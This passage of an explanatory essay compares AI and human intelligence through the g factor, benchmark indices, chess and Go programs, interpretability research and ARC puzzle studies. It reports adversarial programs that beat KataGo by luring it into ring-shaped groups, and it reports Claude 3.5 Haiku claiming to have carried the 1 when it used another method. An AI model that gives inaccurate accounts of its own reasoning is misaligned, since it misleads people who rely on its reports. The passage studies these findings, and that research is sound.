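Another of their results is that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. If two agents are different, they act differently in some situation. We can then design an environment that leads up to that situation and afterwards rewards either one forever and the other never. The improved AI is better than the person at everything only because we are comparing them on just three subjects.

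These environments are contrived, and doing badly in one built to punish her first move would not make someone a bad doctor. Leike and Hutter call the reference machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a natural one, and they describe a serious attempt that failed. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already shown that the measure is biased unless we restrict the choice of reference machine. Mathematics alone doesn't determine which tasks should count, so we have to decide which ones we care about. Whether a machine does those tasks better than we do is then a matter of fact.

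### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that we also ask how similar an intelligence is to ours. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us, and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. Familiarity can be outward or inward. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI the strangest intelligence we have met so far.

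We can infer less from a single test when an AI does not think like a human. Neither a bizarre mistake, such as misreading a slightly altered image, nor a high IQ score shows whether the AI is weak or strong at other things.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they far exceed humans in some ways and have serious deficits in others. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, for example, but they also make things up and tell users what they want to hear. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the idea of savant syndrome, which seems to be the source of the name.) Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system whose cognitive behaviour is indistinguishable from a normal human's. She doubts that anyone will ever build one, since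 developers would have to make their systems worse at what they already do best. An AI could therefore become superintelligent without passing through a human-like stage, and people waiting for that stage as a warning could miss what is happening.

In the example, the AI's planning score rises from 20 to 75. With equal weights, the AI draws level with the person when that score reaches 25. Its scores are then 95, 90 and 25, while the person's are 70, 70 and 70, so it overtakes the person without having a similar mix of abilities.

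Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages as long as our architecture differs from AI's. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from strangeness. A strange system's abilities will be uneven compared with ours, but it could still outperform us even where it is weakest. The improved AI, for example, is much better at mathematics than at planning, but it outperforms the person at both.

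### Do different abilities compete?

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that there is such a thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial. She thinks there are several intelligences, which partly conflict. One is exploring, which means trying things out to learn how the world works. Another is exploiting, which means using what you already know to get what you want. Time spent on one can't be spent on the other. A third is caring for someone else, which involves putting their goals before your own. If she is right, a mind can't have more of every kind of intelligence at once.

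Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made an earlier case against the single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. He asks us to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a blue whale, but nobody has a measure for doing so. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it also has abilities that are weaker than ours. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

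This goes too far, since a system that beat us at every task we care about would be smarter than us in a meaningful sense. Kelly also argues that no such system will exist because every design involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialised machine, just as a Swiss army knife is a poor screwdriver. But a general system could outperform people without matching the best specialised machines. Trade-offs also matter most when resources are fixed, and developers can add more computing power and data. We can check whether AI abilities compete with each other by looking at whether systems that improve at one task get worse at others.

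### Why test scores go together

Among people, different mental abilities tend to go together. In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and psychologists have since found the same pattern across almost all mental tests. They summarise it with a single number for each person, the g factor (g for "general"). In a varied set of tests, g typically accounts for about 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people.

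This counts against part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case. They follow the psychologist Howard Gardner in saying that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans, but the evidence for g is better than that suggests. Still, g need not be a single thing in the brain. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on a large random selection of small, unrelated abilities, because any two tests would share some of them.

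Similarly, AI models that are better at one thing have so far tended to be better at most things, which is not what we would expect from Kelly's trade-offs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI). The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

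The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this pattern to give each AI model a single score. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a simple version:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent, and gives 50 per cent when capability equals difficulty. Ho and colleagues set D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, a test of using common sense to interpret sentences. They estimate a capability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83 and 93 per cent.

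To find these numbers, a computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of all possible combinations. That was enough to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number for each model accounts for an average of 81 per cent of the variation in scores.

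Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully capture what an AI model can do. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the name "Claudiness" for the main pattern that remains after accounting for general capability.

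The correlations also partly reflect the passage of time. Epoch AI points out that AI models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet tend to know more words because they are older.

The index also has the problem of weights. Ho and colleagues admit that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, just as splitting mathematics did in the example. The benchmarks they selected probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and the index leaves out speed and price, which count towards effectiveness.

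Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that equal steps on the index needn't be equal improvements, just as going from an IQ of 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain as going from 85 to 100. This matters more for judging whether progress is speeding up than for judging which of two systems is ahead.

### Comparing across populations

Within one population, correlations like these are useful for prediction. If a person does well on a few varied tests, we can expect them to do fairly well on others, and the same goes for an AI model of a familiar type. This is a good reason to give each person or model a single score.

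People who score well on one test tend to score well on others because of things that differ between people, such as genes, health and schooling. AI models show a similar pattern, largely because developers use more computing power and better training methods, which improve many abilities at once. But a person differs from an AI model in more than computing power, so we can't use either pattern to predict how the two will compare, or to show that they belong on the same scale.

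One skill is a weaker guide to a machine's other abilities than to a person's. Someone who can multiply eight-digit numbers in their head is probably good at other things too, but a pocket calculator can only do arithmetic. Language models are far more general, but they can still combine strengths and weaknesses in ways we wouldn't expect from people. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

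To compare two groups on one test, psychologists normally require that people with the same underlying ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. If a language model and a person get the same total on an IQ test but completely different questions are hard for each, the test probably isn't measuring the same thing in both. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point, saying that any link between IQ tests and broader abilities holds, at best, "in one species".

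Ho and colleagues connect their index to people by comparing it with "time horizons", which measure how long people need for the tasks that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Models that score higher on the index tend to have longer time horizons, and the fit is good. But this comparison uses human working time to measure tasks and doesn't place a human on the scale. To find out whether an AI outperforms people at a job, we have to test both on that job's tasks.

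Chilson and Schwitzgebel end by considering moral standing, that is, whether an AI's interests matter for its own sake. If intelligence itself gives a being moral standing, then an AI with a strange intelligence could have it without being much like us. But perhaps intelligence matters only because, in the creatures we know, it usually goes together with something else, such as sentience (the capacity to feel) or membership in a moral community. In that case, we couldn't infer an AI's moral standing from its intelligence alone, because an AI with a strange intelligence might be highly intelligent without feeling anything.

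## What do chess and Go show about winning without human methods?

Board games make it unusually easy to test people and machines on the same task. The rules define winning, and players have recorded millions of games. Researchers can therefore measure a program's strength and, separately, how often it chooses the move a person chose.

### How Deep Blue and Kasparov chose their moves

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, according to *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (van Gelder, 1997). The opponent has about 35 replies to each, so there are about 1,225 ways to continue after one move by each side. After three moves by each side, there are about 1.8 billion. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue could have gone through all of these in nine seconds. Searching four moves by each side would have taken it over three hours, and searching five would have taken about five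 months.

A chess program therefore has to stop looking ahead at some point and give each position it has reached a score, such as +3 if it is well ahead or −5 if it is losing badly. It assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the opponent's possible replies to move A lead to +3 or −5, and those to move B lead to +1 or 0. The program chooses B, because A loses against a good opponent. This method also saves time. If the program has already calculated that B leads to at least 0 and then finds the reply to A that leads to −5, it can drop A without checking the other replies.

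Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997 by combining human chess knowledge with far more searching than a person could do. Its developers, who included an international grandmaster, spent years refining rules of thumb about which positions are good and which moves deserve a closer look. Van Gelder thinks this knowledge mattered even more than the computer's speed.

According to van Gelder, Kasparov considered at most a few hundred sequences of moves before choosing a move. In *A Gamut of Games*, Schaeffer (2001) estimates that a person examines 2 positions a second. At that rate, a person would examine 360 positions in three minutes, while Deep Blue would examine 36 billion. A grandmaster can manage with so few by recognising the type of position and calculating only the moves that look promising.

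The human figures are rough, and they leave out any unconscious comparison of positions of the kind McDermott suggested. The difference in searching barely showed in the moves. Van Gelder reports that Kasparov could no longer reliably tell from the moves alone whether he was playing a human or a machine.

### Learning Go without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Its developers had first trained it to predict the moves of human experts and then let it improve by playing against itself. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, left out the human games. Their new program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned by repeating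 a cycle:

1. A neural network takes in the position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. The program uses these numbers to look ahead. It follows the more promising moves, asks the network about the positions they lead to, and averages the answers. It does this 1,600 times, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
3. It plays a move that this search favours, which is usually better than the network's own first guess.
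4. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its guesses come closer to the results of the search, and its estimates of the winner come closer to what happened.

The improved network then makes the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

"Without human knowledge" is slightly too strong, because Silver and colleagues gave the program the rules, built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, and used a network design from image recognition. But its training included no examples of human play.

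They then trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves, using games from KGS, an online Go server where most players are amateurs. They tested both networks on professional games by counting how often each network's first choice matched the professional's move.

| Program | What it learned from | Agreement with professionals | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained | Games on KGS | 54.3% | Lost to the self-play program once that had trained for less than 24 hours |
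| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | Three days of self-play | 49.0% | Beat the AlphaGo that had defeated Lee, 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% | Beat AlphaGo Master, 89–11 |

The network that was better at predicting professionals' moves was the weaker player, which suggests that playing well does not require playing like a professional.

The result has limits, though. The human-trained network mostly copied amateurs, so one trained only on professional games might have done better. The self-play programs also agreed with the professional about half the time, in a game that usually offers many legal moves, so their play wasn't very alien. The larger of the two self-play networks was stronger and played more like professionals. Some moves are good whoever finds them, so a program can come to resemble experts by getting better at the game.

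AlphaGo Master used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started training on human games, and its developers gave it hand-designed information about Go. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games did not stop it from outplaying humans. But its rating was 4,858, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. We can't tell how much of that gap came from the human games, because the hand-designed information may also have affected Master's play.

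AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in an unusual order. After three hours it captured stones greedily, much as human beginners do, and within three days it had found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use. It later favored previously unknown variations. But it mastered "ladders" late, although these long zigzag captures are among the first things people learn about the game.

A program can learn to win without human examples and still arrive at something like a human expert's way of choosing moves, at least when described broadly. With its search switched off, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the early AlphaGo that beat the European champion. So the network can evaluate a position well without looking ahead, and the search then explores a small number of promising lines. That seems closer to Kasparov's approach than to Deep Blue's, even though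 Deep Blue had a grandmaster's help and AlphaGo Zero had none.

The method also worked for games other than Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version that also taught itself chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

### A chess program built to play like people

Maia is a chess program designed to match human moves rather than to win. Its developers sorted games from the website Lichess by the players' ratings and, for each rating range, trained a separate network on about 12 million games. Maia picks a move from the network's probabilities without searching ahead.

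*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that Maia predicts more than 50 per cent of moves by players rated 1100, who are far below master level, while Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine, matches about 35 per cent. Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, does better than Stockfish, but the original Maia paper, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), found that it matched at most 46 per cent of human moves.

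Weaker versions of a chess engine didn't play like weaker people. One version of Leela matched 40 per cent of human moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so it didn't play like humans of any particular level. Maia's lead over the engines in matching human moves shrinks to about 5 percentage points among stronger players, because they more often find the moves that engines prefer.

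Maia shows that developers can aim at similarity or at strength and get quite different programs, but it doesn't show that human-like play has to be weak. Its developers trained it on ordinary players' games and deliberately left out search, and an accurate copy of a 1100-rated player shouldn't win like a grandmaster. The AlphaGo Zero experiment is better evidence on that point, because Silver and colleagues wanted to know which network would win. *Maia-2* (2024), a successor to Maia, replaces the separate networks with one model for all skill levels and is still designed to predict human moves rather than to beat people.

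### How a weak player can beat a superhuman program

KataGo is a freely available Go program that learns much as AlphaGo Zero did and plays far above the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These attackers played against a copy of KataGo that could no longer learn, and they could check how its network would respond to any position. The more successful attacker needed about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

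The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. After a simple ban on passing early, it lost all 1,000 games.

The second attacker was much harder to stop. It draws KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. When KataGo was set to search enough to play well above the level of the best humans, it still lost 97.3 per cent of games to this attacker.

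Ordinary amateurs beat the attacker at Go. It defeats KataGo, which defeats professionals, only by exploiting a specific weakness.

People can exploit the same weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost unbeatable. Others have since used the method against several leading programs. It is less clear whether a typical amateur could learn it as easily.

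KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings in them. This protected it against the original attacker only until Wang and colleagues trained that attacker further and it began winning again. *Beyond the Board*, a later account by the same group, describes a new attacker that beat the December 2023 version of KataGo. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues report another that beat the May 2024 version.

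| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest in 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Strongest in 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| Strongest in 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, after defensive training | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, after defensive training | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

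The attackers differ between versions, and some win rates come from only 40 or 50 games, so the table doesn't show whether KataGo was getting safer over time. KataGo does better against any one attacker when it searches more, but it still lost most games when searching 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but the researchers could beat each defence by training a new attacker against it.

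These results suggest that a superhuman program can still be worse than humans at some parts of the game. Wang and colleagues say that KataGo makes mistakes that a human would avoid. Reliability is part of effectiveness, and it matters a great deal when someone is looking for weaknesses, as in computer network security. A program that beats every professional but loses to a known trick could be the wrong choice for such work.

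KataGo's victories over normal opponents still count despite these attacks. The attacks also relied on an advantage that nobody has over a human player, because the copy of KataGo couldn't learn from its defeats. A person who lost a ring of stones this way would probably watch out for it in the next game. Nobody can play millions of practice games against a grandmaster who never learns from them, so we don't know what blind spots a similar search would find in people. Wang and colleagues add that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

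### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People might be able to learn a machine's methods even when those methods differ from their own. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, using chess ideas taken from AlphaZero. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that went with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it helped another AI program choose AlphaZero's moves and fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted human games.

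They then picked positions in which each pattern was strong and turned them into puzzles for four grandmasters, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one slightly below. The grandmasters solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then solved a new set based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

All four improved their scores, from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44.

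In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it to a more exposed square, where the opponent would want to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around the opponent's king, which later makes it worthwhile to give up the queen. Provoking a pawn like this is an old idea, but combining it with a long-term queen sacrifice seemed new, since players learn not to give up their most valuable piece for less valuable ones. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the calculations, and went from solving none of the four puzzles on this idea to solving two of four new ones.

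The experiment was very small. Each grandmaster had only 12 or 16 puzzles in each test, so the rise from 38 to 44 per cent amounts to one extra puzzle. Together, the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The second set may have been easier, and the grandmasters may have improved just by getting used to this kind of puzzle. The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, so they don't show that anyone won more games afterwards. In the second test, the grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

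Still, their comments suggest that they understood the plans, which fits with earlier research that found familiar human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people more in when it uses ideas than in the ideas themselves. People learn which ideas usually suit which positions and stop considering the others, while AlphaZero never picked up those habits. If so, some of the machine play that looks alien is within human reach, and people missed it because they had stopped considering those ideas in those positions.

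### What is special about games

Three features of chess and Go made this kind of learning possible. The rules are fixed and complete, so a program can work out what position each move leads to. Games can be played entirely inside a computer, so the program can practice quickly. Every game ends with a clear result, which shows whether the program played well.

AlphaGo Zero relied heavily on all three. It played 4.9 million games of Go in three days, which would take a person playing one game a day more than 13,000 years. Chollet's definition of intelligence is based on how efficiently a system learns, so by that definition AlphaGo Zero is much less impressive than a professional who learned from a few thousand games. But it still wins, which is what matters to someone who only wants the best move.

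Most work lacks at least one of these features. A doctor can't try a million treatments on a patient and start again after each failure. A novel has no final score. A company's competitors can change the rules or do something that no simulation included. Mathematical proofs are closer to Go, because a computer can check some of them step by step. Drawing on games and other fields, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods with lots of computing power tend to beat built-in human knowledge, which he calls the "bitter lesson". The Go results alone can't establish this for open-ended work.

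In 1997, Van Gelder similarly distinguished common sense from formal domains like chess, and thought machines might take centuries to master common sense. His example of common sense was conversation, and language models became fluent at it within about 25 years. But they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so their success doesn't show that self-play would have worked for conversation.

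Weather forecasting is an example outside games. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from about four decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next six hours. It then uses each prediction to make the next one, up to ten days ahead. In its developers' tests, it was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90 per cent of the measures they compared. They couldn't train it on invented weather, as AlphaGo Zero trained on games against itself, but they had a long record of real weather and could check each forecast against what happened.

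GraphCast shows that a system can learn to predict well from past data without being programmed with meteorologists' equations. But it was mainly compared with a physics simulation running on a supercomputer, not with human forecasters. Neither system forecasts the way a human would, so GraphCast's success is weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero's about whether machines need to think like us to outperform us.

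## How far do today's language models think like people?

AlphaGo Zero learned Go from its own games and GraphCast learned from weather records, so it would not be surprising if neither thought like a person. Language models are a harder case because they learn from human writing. Their similarity to us is a matter of degree, and the evidence is mixed. Some studies measure how closely a model's behavior matches people's, while others look for similarities in its internal processes, which they examine directly or infer from its answers.

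### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, reaches some of its answers. Units in a neural network are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated jobs, so the researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features". Each feature tends to become active for one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers worked out which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then tested their account by suppressing or boosting those features in the original model.

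Claude can complete "36+59=" with 95 without writing out any working. Lindsey and colleagues found two routes running side by side:

1. Some features register roughly how big the numbers are, while others register their exact last digits.
2. One route combines the rough sizes, something near 36 and something near 60, and arrives at a total near 92.
3. The other route combines the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5, which Claude seems to have memorised like an entry in a table.
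4. Later features put the two results together. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The school method is to write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1. Claude carries nothing and instead uses its rough estimate to find the tens digit. This works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said that it had carried the 1, as a person would, but it had used a different method that people don't use. Claude presumably learned to explain sums from people's explanations, but it learned to do them by having to predict the right number.

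This is evidence that the model works differently from a person, though people also give unreliable accounts of their own methods. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people gave plausible but wrong reasons for their own choices. People also estimate, and many of us know without working it out that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Nobody has traced a person's brain through the same sum in this much detail, so we can't say exactly how much the two processes differ.

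Some of Claude's other processes look more like human thinking. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answers Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered Sacramento, which suggests it wasn't just repeating a memorised sentence. A person would probably take the same two steps, though Claude also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin in parallel.

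Claude can also plan ahead. When it had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. According to the Alignment Forum discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's blog post on this research, Claude did something similar in a mathematical example, where it settled on the number that the calculation should reach and then found steps that led there. People do the same when they have been told the answer to a homework problem.

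These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems. This selection may make Claude look more human than it is, because researchers label features with human concepts, and the prompts they couldn't make sense of may be the ones that Claude handles least like a person. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and newer models may add numbers differently.

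### Human rules and machine shortcuts

Researchers can also investigate how a model solves a problem by asking it for the rule it used. ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles in the same format as Chollet's ARC but simpler, each based on one of 16 ideas, such as "above and below" or "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to produce the finished grid and state the rule in words. The human answers and rules used for comparison came from an earlier study.

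The researchers classified the rules by hand. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects, and a human participant gave that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples, but it was a shortcut, because the colour numbers were arbitrary codes. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude listed the colours that occurred least often and picked the one with the second-lowest number, which happened to be right.

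The models saw the grids either as text, with a digit for each colour, or as images, while people saw only images. The table shows results with medium reasoning effort, when the models could write and run code. The last four columns divide the correct grids by the kind of rule that came with them.

| Solver and format | Correct grids | Intended rule | Shortcut | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
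| o3, text | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| o3, images | 29% | 70% | 19% | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 7% | 58% | 6% | 33% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 6% | 79% | 4% | 18% | 0% |
| People, images | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

On text, o3 got slightly more grids right than people did, but about 27 per cent of its correct grids came with a shortcut or a wrong rule. For people the figure is about 7 per cent, or 9 per cent excluding the rules that nobody could classify. If all the unclassified rules had been shortcuts, the figure for people would have been 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That seems unlikely, but the unclassified rules make the gap less certain than it looks.

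The wording of the rules supports the same conclusion. People wrote more about objects, shapes and lines, while the models wrote more about cells, rows and values.

The models did far worse with images, partly because they often misjudged the size of the grid. But o3 stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the image puzzles, though it completed only 29 per cent correctly. For Gemini, the figures were 24 and 6 per cent. The models often recognised the rule a person would use but failed to apply it, so accuracy alone understated how much they resembled people.

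People and models also differed outwardly in which puzzles were hard for them. People did best on puzzles about cleaning up a messy pattern, getting 89 per cent right, while o3 got 47 per cent right when given the puzzles as text. On counting puzzles, o3 got 80 per cent right and people got 61 per cent. Beger and colleagues found no significant correlation between which ideas were hard for people and which were hard for models.

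In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people, who solved about 80 to 90 per cent of them with up to three attempts each. Those who went wrong often gave the same wrong answer. A model that thought like a person should tend to give those answers too, and checking for this would be a stricter test than comparing accuracy.

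The rules that models state are meant to show whether they reason like people, but these rules are still outputs, and Claude's account of its addition shows that a model can describe a method it didn't use. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rules matched the grids in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined. For correct grids, a match is weak evidence that the model used the rule, because different methods can give the same answer, just as carrying the 1 also gives 95. But the rules also matched incorrect grids. If a model states an odd rule and makes exactly the mistake that the rule predicts, it probably used something like that rule.

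It's also possible that people would take numerical shortcuts if they had to solve the puzzles as grids of digits. Nobody has tested this.

### The same test on newer models

The three models in the ConceptARC study are more than a year old. In a small follow-up, Beger and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.2 on ordinary ARC puzzles in which they changed only the digits, replacing each with a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "@" for 3. Accuracy on the original ARC fell from 77 to 63 per cent in one run and from 81 to 67 per cent in another. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23 to about 15 per cent on average. The researchers suspect that the model became too used to digits during training. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for it to read.

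In 2023, one group of researchers found that GPT-3 matched human accuracy on letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" Other researchers then altered the puzzles in ways that did not affect people's accuracy, but the accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-4 fell.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They reasoned that someone who has grasped a puzzle's rule should be able to use it in several ways. For each of 400 ARC puzzles, they asked the models to do five things besides the usual one:

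- write a program that carries out the rule
- say which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The three leading models solved 84 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the usual format. Each of the five models passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles, and on 1 to 8 per cent of 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote.

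Some of this drop is arithmetic, because a model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time if the results were independent. The models did better than independence would predict, so their abilities to use a rule in different ways are somewhat correlated. Still, models sometimes wrote a correct program for a rule and then gave an answer that the program would have rejected. This is less surprising given that they did each test in a separate session and couldn't look back at the program.

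A bigger problem is that no group of ordinary people took the five tests. Members of the research team checked only that the new puzzles could be solved in the usual format. Many people can follow a rule of grammar but would struggle to write it down. The study shows that current models can solve a puzzle without being able to use its rule flexibly, but not how much larger this gap is in models than in people.

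### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also make excellent predictions without having learned the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately.

They then gave it a little training on a related task, which was to predict the force acting on a planet. According to Newton's law of gravitation, that force is:

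F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. A model that used this law to predict orbits should have learned the new task easily, but the tested model's predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues also used a program to search for the formula that best fitted those predictions. The formulas it found looked little like Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

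The network was trained only on orbits, so we can learn little from it about large language models. The researchers therefore also gave general language models some examples of forces and asked them to predict the rest. These models also failed to apply Newton's law, even though they can recite it.

The study infers how the network works internally from its behaviour on a new task, which is a better test than its accuracy on the old one. But it compares the network with a law of physics, not with people. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them, and people catch balls without knowing any mechanics. The network's failure to match the law therefore doesn't show that it thinks unlike a human.

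### A model trained on human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues set out to make a language model behave like people. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 further on over ten million choices people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts what a participant will choose next. In nearly all of the experiments, it predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built.

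One of these experiments is the two-step task. You choose one of two rockets, each of which usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other planet 30 per cent of the time. There you choose one of two aliens, who may have treasure. Each alien's chance of having treasure changes gradually during the game.

Suppose your rocket goes to its less usual planet and you find treasure there. You could repeat what worked and take the same rocket again, or you could consider where the rockets usually go and switch to the other one, which is more likely to reach that planet. People mix these two strategies in different proportions. When Centaur played the game itself, it reproduced this range, including the people who plan badly. It also worked when Binz and colleagues replaced the rockets with magic carpets.

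This is strong evidence of outward similarity. Binz and colleagues went further and presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. They reported that the extra training also brought Centaur's internal activity closer to people's, because it became better at predicting brain scans from people playing the two-step task.

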